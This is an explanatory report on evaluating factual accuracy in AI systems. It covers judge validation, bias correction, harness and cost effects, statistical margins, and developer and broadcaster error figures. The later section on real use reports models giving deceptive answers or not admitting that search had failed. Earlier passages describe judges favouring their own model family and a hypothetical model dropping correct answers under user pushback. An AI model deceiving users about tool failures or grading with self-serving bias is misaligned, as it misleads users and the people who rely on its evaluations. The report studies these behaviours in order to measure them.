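Fan and colleagues also had one annotator review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The annotator agreed with 94% of the decisions about references and 86% of those about support. That annotator could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised agreement. Neither check covered medicine or coding.

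### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may score its own answers highly because it is biased or because they are better. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent gold judgments of them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses other judges' rankings instead. Eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and on average each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did. Even models whose answers ranked among the weakest showed the bias.

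The preference can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, changing the judge left the comparisons between models largely unchanged, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also agreed least with human annotators.

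These studies measured preferences or acceptability, which are more a matter of taste than whether a page supports a claim, so the bias may be smaller in factual checks. HalluHard's results can't show whether it is, because its judge, GPT-5-mini, belongs to the same family as several of the models it grades, and the published agreement figures combine all the answers. An evaluator could test this by comparing how often the judge wrongly fails claims from its own family and from others, with human labels as the standard. Choosing a judge from another company helps but doesn't guarantee unbiased grading, because earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models that function similarly to them.

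### Reported errors counted as assertions

An agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has noticed a mistake, but a judge told to flag any statement that conflicts with the facts will count that sentence as an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) measured how much this distorted a test of agents working in teams.

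In the main task, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one version the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent's output went to the other two. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received six facts about the trip and listed those that each output contradicted. The error rate measured with this judge rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with them, which looked like an error spreading among the agents.

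Judges from three companies re-scored 1,832 saved outputs, including some from a second task and other agents, by labelling each fact. They distinguished wrong values that an output asserted as its own from those it attributed to another source. Each fact received the majority label. These are the results for the main task.

| Share of facts | No messages | All messages shared |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% |
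| Wrong value mentioned in any way | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% |

An apparent rise of 26.5 percentage points became a fall of 2.1 points (95% interval −4.6 to +0.4). When the agents shared messages, the planner and advisor attributed the wrong city to another source in 49 of 50 outputs and gave only the right city in the remaining output. Rodrigues withdrew an earlier preprint claim that sharing messages spreads errors. The preprint's runs cannot be regraded because they saved the judge's summaries instead of the agents' outputs.

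Humans have not yet validated the new labels, and only ten trials had full message sharing. The agents were also prompted to point out conflicts, which probably produced more reports than usual. In a later set of 40 trials per version, two Claude models acted as judges. Sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points when both judges had to identify an error for it to count, but raised it by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. The evidence that the original judge counted reports as errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that sharing messages does no harm.

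A judge that counts quoted errors as assertions favours teams whose agents ignore or conceal one another's errors. It can also misjudge a single agent, for example one that quotes an outdated web page in order to reject it. Asking the judge to label assertions and attributions separately takes no extra calls. Rodrigues also recommends including a case with known asserted errors, to make sure the score can detect them.

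### Correcting the error rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. (Papers that treat a correct answer as the positive case swap the two terms.) The observed error rate includes the errors the judge catches and its false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

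Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 30% of claims. The true error rate is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. Among 1,000 claims, 200 are false and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 120 of the 800 accurate claims, so 40% of its flags are false alarms.

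*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the quality of the system being graded. This judge overstates error rates below 60% and understates those above. Good and bad systems therefore look more alike than they are, and a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.5.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity come from a limited human sample. If *o* is the observed rate, *e* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity, the standard error is approximately

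SE = √[o(1 − o)/n + e²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²·q(1 − q)/m₀]/(s + q − 1)

where n is the number of claims the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of false and sound claims in the human sample. With 1,500 graded claims and 100 human-labelled claims of each kind, the corrected rate of 20% has a margin of about 8 points either way. Most of that comes from the uncertain specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which kind of claim adds more uncertainty, then labelling more of that kind. With 40 false and 160 sound claims, the margin falls to about 7 points.

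This calculation treats claims as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of comments on scientific papers, handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty, and recalculating the corrected rate each time. For a factuality test, the evaluator would resample whole answers or runs.

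The correction formula can't fix the results of a very insensitive judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge used to evaluate agents that handled transactions for real users. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity. An observed rate below 1 − specificity also gives a negative result, which usually means the specificity estimate is wrong or doesn't apply to these outputs.

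### When the judge treats systems unequally

The correction can change which system looks better. This can happen, for example, when a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both systems, X and Y, but wrongly fails more of X's sound claims, perhaps because X cites long PDFs that the judge often can't read.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 30% | 25% |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
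| Corrected error rate | 14% | 19% |

The correction reverses the ranking, so X now looks better than Y. If the evaluator had measured specificity only on Y's claims and used 0.90 for both, X's corrected figure would have been 25%, and the correction would have widened the false gap.

Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. Both judges did worse on Gemma 3's answers, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't be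 the only explanation for the difference.

When Fiedler used one model's calibration for both models, the less accurate model came out ahead in one comparison, with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared correction was worse than no correction. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a corrected comparison. A small measured difference in J isn't enough to show that sharing a correction is safe, because a small sample of human labels can easily miss a real difference.

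### A validation procedure

The sample that humans check should include outputs from every system and deployment mode under comparison. It also has to include claims the judge passed, because reviewing only the claims it flagged can't reveal the errors it missed. Annotators shouldn't know which system wrote an output or what the judge decided.

When each system has its own sample, there is a more precise way to use the labels than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the example above, the judge flags 30% of claims. People check 100 random flagged claims and find that 60% are real errors, then check 100 random passed claims and find that about 3% are errors. The true rate is

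0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 20%

The margin is about 4 points either way, half what the formula gives with the same number of human labels. But the two percentages apply only to the system and question set they came from. If a system made more errors, more of its passed claims would be wrong, even if the judge were equally good at spotting errors. Reusing a calibration on new outputs requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and evidence that neither has changed.

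Human checking takes time. HalluHard's annotators spent about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking 200 claims for each of four systems in each of two modes would take each annotator more than 130 hours. Checks against material already in the record are faster. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 runs by research agents with the web pages at hand, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each action or claim. One pass through the roughly 8,800 actions and claims still took 25 to 50 hours. The annotators' kappa was 0.83 before they discussed their disagreements.

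Experts should settle the disagreements, but they also need help. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts on claims with known correct verdicts, taken from long research reports. Working alone, the experts were confident but right only 60.8% of the time. They did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdict and reasons, accepting many of its correct verdicts and rejecting many of its wrong ones. They improved further with stronger agents. A sensible order is to collect blind labels first, then show an expert the competing verdicts with the evidence for each. Comparing the blind labels with the final ones shows how much the second stage changed. The expert should also review some claims on which everyone agreed, since the annotators and the judge may have relied on the same misleading source.

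The judge has to stay the same throughout a comparison, including the exact model, the prompt, the search tool and the limit on reply length. Rewording the prompt can change the results even when the definitions stay the same. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Rodrigues' later tests showed almost no effect of message sharing on asserted errors under the original prompt, but a rise of 2.5 points under a paraphrase. If a component changes, the evaluator should run the new judge on the human-labelled sample and regrade every system. To make this possible, the evaluator should save every system's outputs, and also the pages the judge read, because web pages may change or disappear.

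Some claims will remain undecided because a page won't open, experts can't agree or the judge's reply is incomplete. Counting these claims as sound can badly distort the results. With two other paraphrases of the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached its length limit before finishing its labels, and missing labels counted as "no error" under the test's rules. With one of these paraphrases, 296 of 648 replies were incomplete, and sharing messages appeared to reduce mentions of wrong values by 15 points. With the paraphrase that left only 54 replies incomplete, mentions rose by 14.5 points.

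An evaluator should publish the share of each system's claims that were left undecided. If 20% of a system's claims are false, 70% are correct and 10% are undecided, its error rate is between 20% and 30%. Leaving out the undecided claims gives about 22%, which is right only if the undecided claims are false as often as the decided ones. Another system with an error rate of 24% and no undecided claims could be better or worse than the first.

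## Comparing systems on equal terms

Even with an accurate judge, a comparison can be unfair. If one system could search the web and another couldn't, or if one made four attempts at each question and the other made one, their error rates don't show which is better. What counts as equal terms also depends on the reader, because a company choosing a finished product needs a different test from a developer choosing a model to build on.

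### Model, harness or product

| Comparison | Question it answers | Same for every system | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare models | Which model makes fewer errors from memory or from documents in the prompt? | Questions, prompt, documents, budget, permission to abstain, no tools | Only the model |
| Models in a common harness | Which model should go into this harness? | All of the above except the ban on tools, plus tools, search engine, retry rules and time limits | The model and how it uses the tools |
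| Products as sold | Which product should a customer choose? | The user's requests, the test dates, a limit on money or time | Model, hidden instructions, tools and harness |

Evaluators can easily overlook whether each system is allowed to abstain. Epoch AI's instruction to guess almost eliminated refusals. If only some systems receive such an instruction, the comparison mostly measures its effect. Evaluators can't control a product's hidden instructions, but they can send every product the same request and count the abstentions.

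The test date matters because web pages change and companies update the model behind a product without renaming it. It is best to test all the systems in the same week, in alternating order, and to repeat a few questions at the end to see whether anything has changed.

A team that already has a model may want to compare harnesses instead. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, tests every harness with the same tasks, exact model, context window (how much text the model can take in at once), deadline, and random seeds. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats, and rules for retrying and stopping, because these are part of what the team is choosing.

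### How much the harness can change

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. These are the success rates of two of the models on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
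| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance. GPT's 19-task lead in PI is too large to be chance, and so is the 38-point change in the gap between the two models from one harness to the other. A failed task isn't always a factual error, but factual error rates from the same runs would probably depend on the harness too.

Some failures had little to do with the model's knowledge. OpenHands stops a run when the agent keeps repeating a failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3. In one of those 48, Kimi had finished designing its solution but sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished.

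Li and colleagues found that models didn't reliably get their best scores in their makers' own harnesses, so testing each model in its maker's harness may not be the fairest comparison. Claude got its highest score in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of the three task sets, but GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts two designs for comparing models. An evaluator can run every model in one harness, which gives a clear ranking for that harness only, or run every model in several harnesses and check whether the ranking stays the same. The second design needs at least two models and two harnesses.

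Their own grid of three models and three harnesses, tested on 100 programming tasks, is weaker evidence than it appears. They count six reversals of order in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one run in 200. They also report that changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model, but a large ratio was likely because they chose models with similar leaderboard scores and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate.

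### The set-up of HalluHard

Fan and colleagues tested multi-turn conversations using the default search settings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. Their results with search therefore compare combinations of a model, a search engine and a set of limits. They left out Gemini's search version because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. They tested open models only without search, because those models' APIs don't include it.

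The results table lists Claude Opus 4.5 with search, at an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, but Gemini 3 Pro only without search, at 61.9%. Without search, Opus 4.5 was at 60.0%, almost level with Gemini. Comparing each company's best result would mislead readers about the models, because the table has no result for Gemini with search. Saving the text of each page when the model retrieves it would let a judge check the claims without opening the links.

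*The FACTS Leaderboard* instead gives every model the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of the tool. This shows which model uses Brave best, but a product's users may get a different engine. Braintrust found that a shared engine removed most of the gap between four models, which suggests that the choice of engine can matter more than the choice of model. Buyers should therefore test each product with the search engine it comes with, while developers who can choose the engine should test models with a shared one.

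Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Fan and colleagues used the defaults in their main results, which were medium for GPT-5.2-thinking and high for Opus 4.5. They also varied the setting on legal questions, without search. The last column below is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims | Failed claims |
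|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning is level with Opus 4.5 at low effort, but at high effort it leads by 19 points. Setting both models to "high" may not make the comparison equal either, because the label can mean different amounts of computation in different models. Comparing them at the same cost, or at several settings each, avoids the need to match labels.

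Effort also changed the number of claims in the models' answers. From low to high effort, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell slightly, but the number of failed claims rose by 19% because its answers contained more claims. The true increase may be larger, since the judge checked no more than five claims per answer. A lawyer who uses the whole answer would have more errors to find at high effort.

Some unequal settings make little difference. Fan and colleagues couldn't give every model the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. To check its effect, they ran Opus 4.5 at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the average hallucination rates were 60.0% and 59.6%, respectively.

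### Counting the cost

The cost of an answer includes everything the system used to produce it, such as search fees, calls to helper models, retries and failed attempts. The largest part is usually the charge for tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The total should exclude the judge's cost, because users don't pay for it.

Token counts alone can be misleading, because providers charge less for input they have stored from an earlier call. On one set of 99 tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 wrote more text in PI than in OpenHands but cost less ($323 versus $498), because PI sent it much less new input. It is therefore best to publish the number of tokens of each type and the dated prices. Waiting time should be reported separately, because a cheap answer that takes an hour is useless to someone on the phone with a customer.

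A fair comparison also has to count the resources used in failed attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the tokens used in all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes. They point out that low token use can simply mean that an agent stopped early. Doing the same calculation with money widens the gap between harnesses in Li and colleagues' tests. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, but $7.73 and $38.07 per solved task. Cost per solved task still leaves out the harm from wrong results, so it can't replace the error rate.

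### A claimed reversal in *The Cost of Knowing*

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Knowing*, argue that leaderboards treat computing as free, so a system can buy a higher score by spending more. In their main test, agents summarised about 800 news articles. An automatic detector scored each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. They call this score H and subtract a penalty for cost, P:

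Q = average of (α·H − β·P)

α is set to 1 and β to 0.01. P combines tokens, model calls, review rounds and running time, each divided by the highest value among the agents in the same match.

Their main example compares Best-of-4, a strategy that makes about four times as many model calls as a single attempt, with the agent Q-Agent A. Best-of-4 has the higher H but the lower Q, which they attribute to its cost. The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last is the difference between H and Q.

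| System | Tokens (millions) | H | Q | Subtracted for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Agent A | 1.36 | 0.9103 | 0.5217 | 0.3886 |
| Q-Agent B | 1.44 | 0.9132 | 0.5132 | 0.4000 |
| Best-of-1 | 1.62 | 0.9144 | 0.5144 | 0.4000 |
| Best-of-2 | 3.40 | 0.9167 | 0.5167 | 0.4000 |
| Best-of-4 | 6.32 | 0.9169 | 0.5169 | 0.4000 |

Best-of-1, Best-of-2 and Best-of-4 all lose exactly 0.4, although Best-of-4 used almost four times as many tokens as Best-of-1. This is probably because each ran without an opponent, so its own token count set the maximum. Q-Agent A lost slightly less because it used slightly fewer tokens than its opponent, Q-Agent B. Q-Agent B scored below Best-of-4 despite using less than a quarter of the tokens.

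The weight is wrong too. With β at 0.01 and a penalty of 0.4, the formula should subtract 0.004, but the paper subtracts about 0.4. Even in a test with β at zero, where cost shouldn't count, an agent with an H of 0.9166 has a Q of 0.5267. A separate test on SimpleQA questions does subtract about 0.004. One appendix table gives Q-Agent A a score of 0.8715 instead of 0.5217, which matches neither subtraction. With the stated weight, Best-of-4 scores 0.9129 and Q-Agent A 0.9064, so the reversal disappears.

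That correction still measures the two systems' resource use on different scales. Weighting the four resources equally reproduces Q-Agent A's published penalty of 0.3886. With the same weights, the penalty falls to about 0.095 if Best-of-4 sets the maximum for both systems. Best-of-4 then wins only if β is below about 0.022. The ranking could therefore reverse, but that depends on a weight that the published scores don't apply consistently. The researchers repeated the match between the two Q-Agents 100 times, which shows that the scores are stable but not that they were calculated correctly.

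### Curves instead of one blended number

The unblended figures support the paper's argument better than Q does. Going from Best-of-1 to Best-of-2 doubled the tokens and raised H by 0.0023. Moving to Best-of-4 nearly doubled the tokens again but raised H by only 0.0002, less than the standard deviation of 0.0009 between repeated trials of Q-Agent A. Readers can see from these figures, without choosing a weight, that the gain from Best-of-4 is too small to justify the extra tokens.

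A good way to publish such results is to plot error rate against cost per task, with a point for every setting of every system. A system is worth considering if no other is both cheaper and more accurate, and the line through these systems is called the Pareto frontier. By the figures above, all five systems are on it, so each could suit some budget. The graph should also show the abstention rate for each point, because a system that declines every question is cheap and makes no errors.

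A buyer who knows the value of a correct answer can then combine the figures for a particular deployment:

V = v·(R − L·W) − m

where v is the value of a correct answer in money, R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers, L is the error penalty, and m is the cost per question. Suppose system A gets 80% right and 10% wrong for 5 cents a question, and system B gets 84% right and 8% wrong for 20 cents. With L at 3.65, the penalty for a chat answer that the user doesn't check, A is worth more if a correct answer is worth $1 (38 cents against 35). If a correct answer is worth $10, B is worth more ($5.28 against $4.30). Any ranking that blends cost and accuracy makes this choice for its readers, often without telling them.

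### Comparing the same questions

Two systems should answer the same questions, and the analysis should use the difference between them on each question. Some questions are hard for everyone, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of questions, the standard error is

SE = s/√n

Kimi K3's results on Terminal-Bench 4 in *Finding the Right Fit* show how much pairing results by task can help. Kimi solved 18 of the 63 tasks in openJiuwen and 11 in DeepSeek Harness, a lead of 11 percentage points for openJiuwen. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. But the outcomes differed on only nine tasks, and Kimi solved eight of those in openJiuwen. Pairing the results reduces the margin to about 9 points, so the interval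 narrowly excludes zero.

The share of questions on which two systems get different results, d, also determines how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n = 7.84·d/δ²

If two systems differ on 15% of questions, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 470 questions, and a gap of 2 points takes about 2,940. A leaderboard of 16 systems has 120 pairs. Even if all the systems were equally good, about six pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level, so the analysis should correct for the number of comparisons.

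### Running the test more than once

The same system can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. With R runs of each question, the variance of the average difference between two systems is

SE² = (b² + w²/R)/n

where b² is the variance between questions and w² the variance between runs of the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that w² is typically larger than b², so a few repeated runs can narrow the margin considerably. More runs never reduce b², however, and only more questions will help with that.

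A common mistake is to treat every run as a new question. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed coding tests that ran each of 99 problems five times. Treating the 495 runs as independent results made the margin of error about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems only. With a suitable analysis, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

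### Claims from the same conversation

Claims from one conversation, like claims from one answer, aren't independent. If each conversation supplies m claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective sample is the number of claims divided by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

HalluHard's 1,500 claims per domain come from 100 conversations, with 15 claims from each. If claims from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, dividing 1,500 by 3.8 gives an effective sample of about 395. At an error rate of 30%, this increases the margin of error from about 2.3 percentage points to 4.5. GPT-5.2's puzzling rise in error rate from 28.8% at low reasoning effort to 33.5% at medium could therefore be chance, but its drop from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort is too large to be explained that way.

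Checking more claims in the same conversations would help very little, because doubling the number to 30 per conversation would raise the effective sample only to about 440. It would be better to use all 250 of HalluHard's opening questions in each domain and check two claims per answer instead of five. The judge would still check 1,500 claims, but the effective sample would be 750 and the margin 3.3 points. The extra expense would come from generating 150 more conversations.

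A comparison between two systems should account for how correlated the differences in their scores are across related questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this correlation within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The median for nine pairs of neighbouring models was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that nearly halved the effective sample size. For one pair, the effective sample size was the number of questions divided by 31.5, because the gap between the two models came mostly from a few subjects.

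The bootstrap, a resampling method, handles pairing, repeated runs and clusters together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) used it on 40 cases with five runs each. Each draw selects 40 cases at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every system's runs on a case together. The difference between two systems is calculated for each draw, and the middle 95% of the differences from 1,000 draws form the interval. The same draws also gave intervals for differences in cost and waiting time. For HalluHard, each draw would select opening questions, along with every system's full conversations about them.

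Many published margins of error are too narrow. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Why one ranking across modes misleads

The error penalty, the judge, and the deployment mode can reverse a ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages accuracy over four tests. In its 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same average.

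| Test | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| Answering from a supplied document | 36.2 | 62.1 |
| Answering with search | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| Answering questions about images | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.3 |

The two models are about 26 points apart on each of the first two tests, but each model leads on one. Opus 4.5 is the better choice for someone who wants summaries of contracts, while someone who asks factual questions without search would get more correct answers from o3. The average is useful only to someone who does all four tasks equally often and is harmed equally by an error in any of them.

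Averages that include agentic work are even harder to interpret, because a conversation test may count false claims while an agent test counts failed tasks. A company that uses a system in several modes can estimate the total cost of errors by multiplying each mode's error rate by its number of requests and its cost per error, then adding the results. Request numbers and error costs will differ at other companies, so a published comparison should give the results for each mode separately.

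### What a published comparison must state

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, asks reports to include at least the model version, harness, tool permissions, retry and timeout rules, execution environment and token use. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, wants leaderboards to require the versions of the harness and the dataset with every submission. Factual error rates need several further details. A complete report states:

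- whether it compares bare models, models in a common harness or products, and which systems it leaves out and why
- the exact model and harness versions, the test dates and every setting that differs from the default
- the full prompt, including what it tells the system about abstaining and about the penalty for errors
- the tools, search engine and documents available to each system
- the limits on effort, tokens, steps, time and retries, and how many attempts each system made before giving its answer
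- where the questions came from, how the evaluator selected them, and whether the results count claims, answers or runs
- the numbers of right, wrong, abstained and undecided results in each mode, and the number of claims per answer
- the judge's version and its accuracy on each system's outputs
- the cost and time per task, including failed attempts, with tokens by type and the date of the prices
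- the difference between systems on the same questions, with its margin, the number of runs and the unit of resampling
- where other people can find the saved outputs, so that they can grade them again

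## Testing benchmark results against errors in real use

A comparison can meet every requirement on that list and still lead a company to choose the wrong system, because it measures errors on the test's questions rather than on the requests the company's users will send. Checking whether a benchmark predicts errors in real use requires measuring errors in both settings.

### Why a score may not carry over

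The most obvious reason that error rates on benchmarks differ from those in real use is that the questions differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and known risks, reports that gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, got 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrong without search. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with search, 4.5% of its claims contained an error.

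The size of an improvement also depends on the questions. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a third-party collection of companies' claims, lists two OpenAI figures for GPT-5.5 Instant. The model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations in which users had reported a factual error.

Single-question tests also leave out what happens when users push back. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time and users challenge a random 20% of answers. If the model abandons 15% of the challenged right answers and corrects half of the challenged wrong ones, its error rate rises from 10% to 11.7%. A model that changes its answers more readily when challenged could have a much higher final error rate with the same test score.

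The product may not run the model that the evaluator tested. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, and switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and its small version 22%. A user could therefore get noticeably different answers after reaching the limit.

Tools also fail in real use, and a benchmark in which search always works can't detect how models differ when that happens. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, its older model o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of tests and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. At those rates, if search failed on 2% of requests, the failures would add misleading answers to about 1.2% of all requests with o3 and 0.2% with gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol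 failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to admit that search was unavailable. But OpenAI ran that test without the instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour, so the rates in those products may be lower.

### Developers' figures from production-like conversations

To measure factual errors in GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the GPT-5 system card gives error rates of 4.5% of claims for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The error rates and the chart's numbers of correct claims imply about 0.3 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and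 about 1.1 for o3.

Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, but 75% is still low for measuring such small error rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 4% of correct claims could account for most of gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% error rate. The large gap between the two models is more reliable than either rate, provided the grader treated both alike.

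OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats this kind of measurement for GPT-5.2 Thinking and describes the model as on par with or slightly better than its predecessor. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that 30% fewer responses contained errors, with maximum reasoning effort and search on. The card also reports that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

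Rates from different cards may not be comparable. The website Aigazine, which read the values from charts in the GPT-5.2 card, gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. If those values are right, the same model's rate per claim had fallen by three-quarters since August while its rate per response had risen by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way the grader split responses into claims would explain this better than a change in the model.

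By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched to conversations flagged by users for the hallucination section of its system card. GPT-6 Astra's card also uses such conversations and reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the error rates are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use, because the sample consists of cases likely to cause errors. The card's factuality results therefore don't show how often Astra misleads ordinary ChatGPT users.

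OpenAI estimates how often other faults occur in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took conversations from the previous model's traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labelled the results for disallowed content. The same method would work for factual errors, but OpenAI would still choose the conversations, run the models and supply the grader. All the rates above are a developer's own figures, and a rival's rate would be comparable only if it came from the same conversations and grader.

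### Journalists' checks of answers about news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists grade more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the four assistants in 14 languages.

*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers studied. The headline overstates the rate of factual error, because the 45% includes answers with missing or misleading sources. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers, and serious sourcing problems affected 31%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, but mainly because of sourcing, so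 it could rank quite differently on accuracy alone.

The BBC had run a smaller study in February 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the 51% rate of significant problems in that study with 37% in the later one. The 37% presumably covers only comparable BBC questions, since the later study's overall rate was 45%. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. An April 2026 article by Çıtak calls the research new but reports the October 2025 figures.

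Part of the gap between the 20% figure and OpenAI's rate of under 1% for current events comes from counting errors per answer rather than per claim. At a 1% error rate per claim, about 10% of answers with ten claims each could contain an error. The models, questions and graders also differed, and journalists may notice a missing qualification that a language model would accept.

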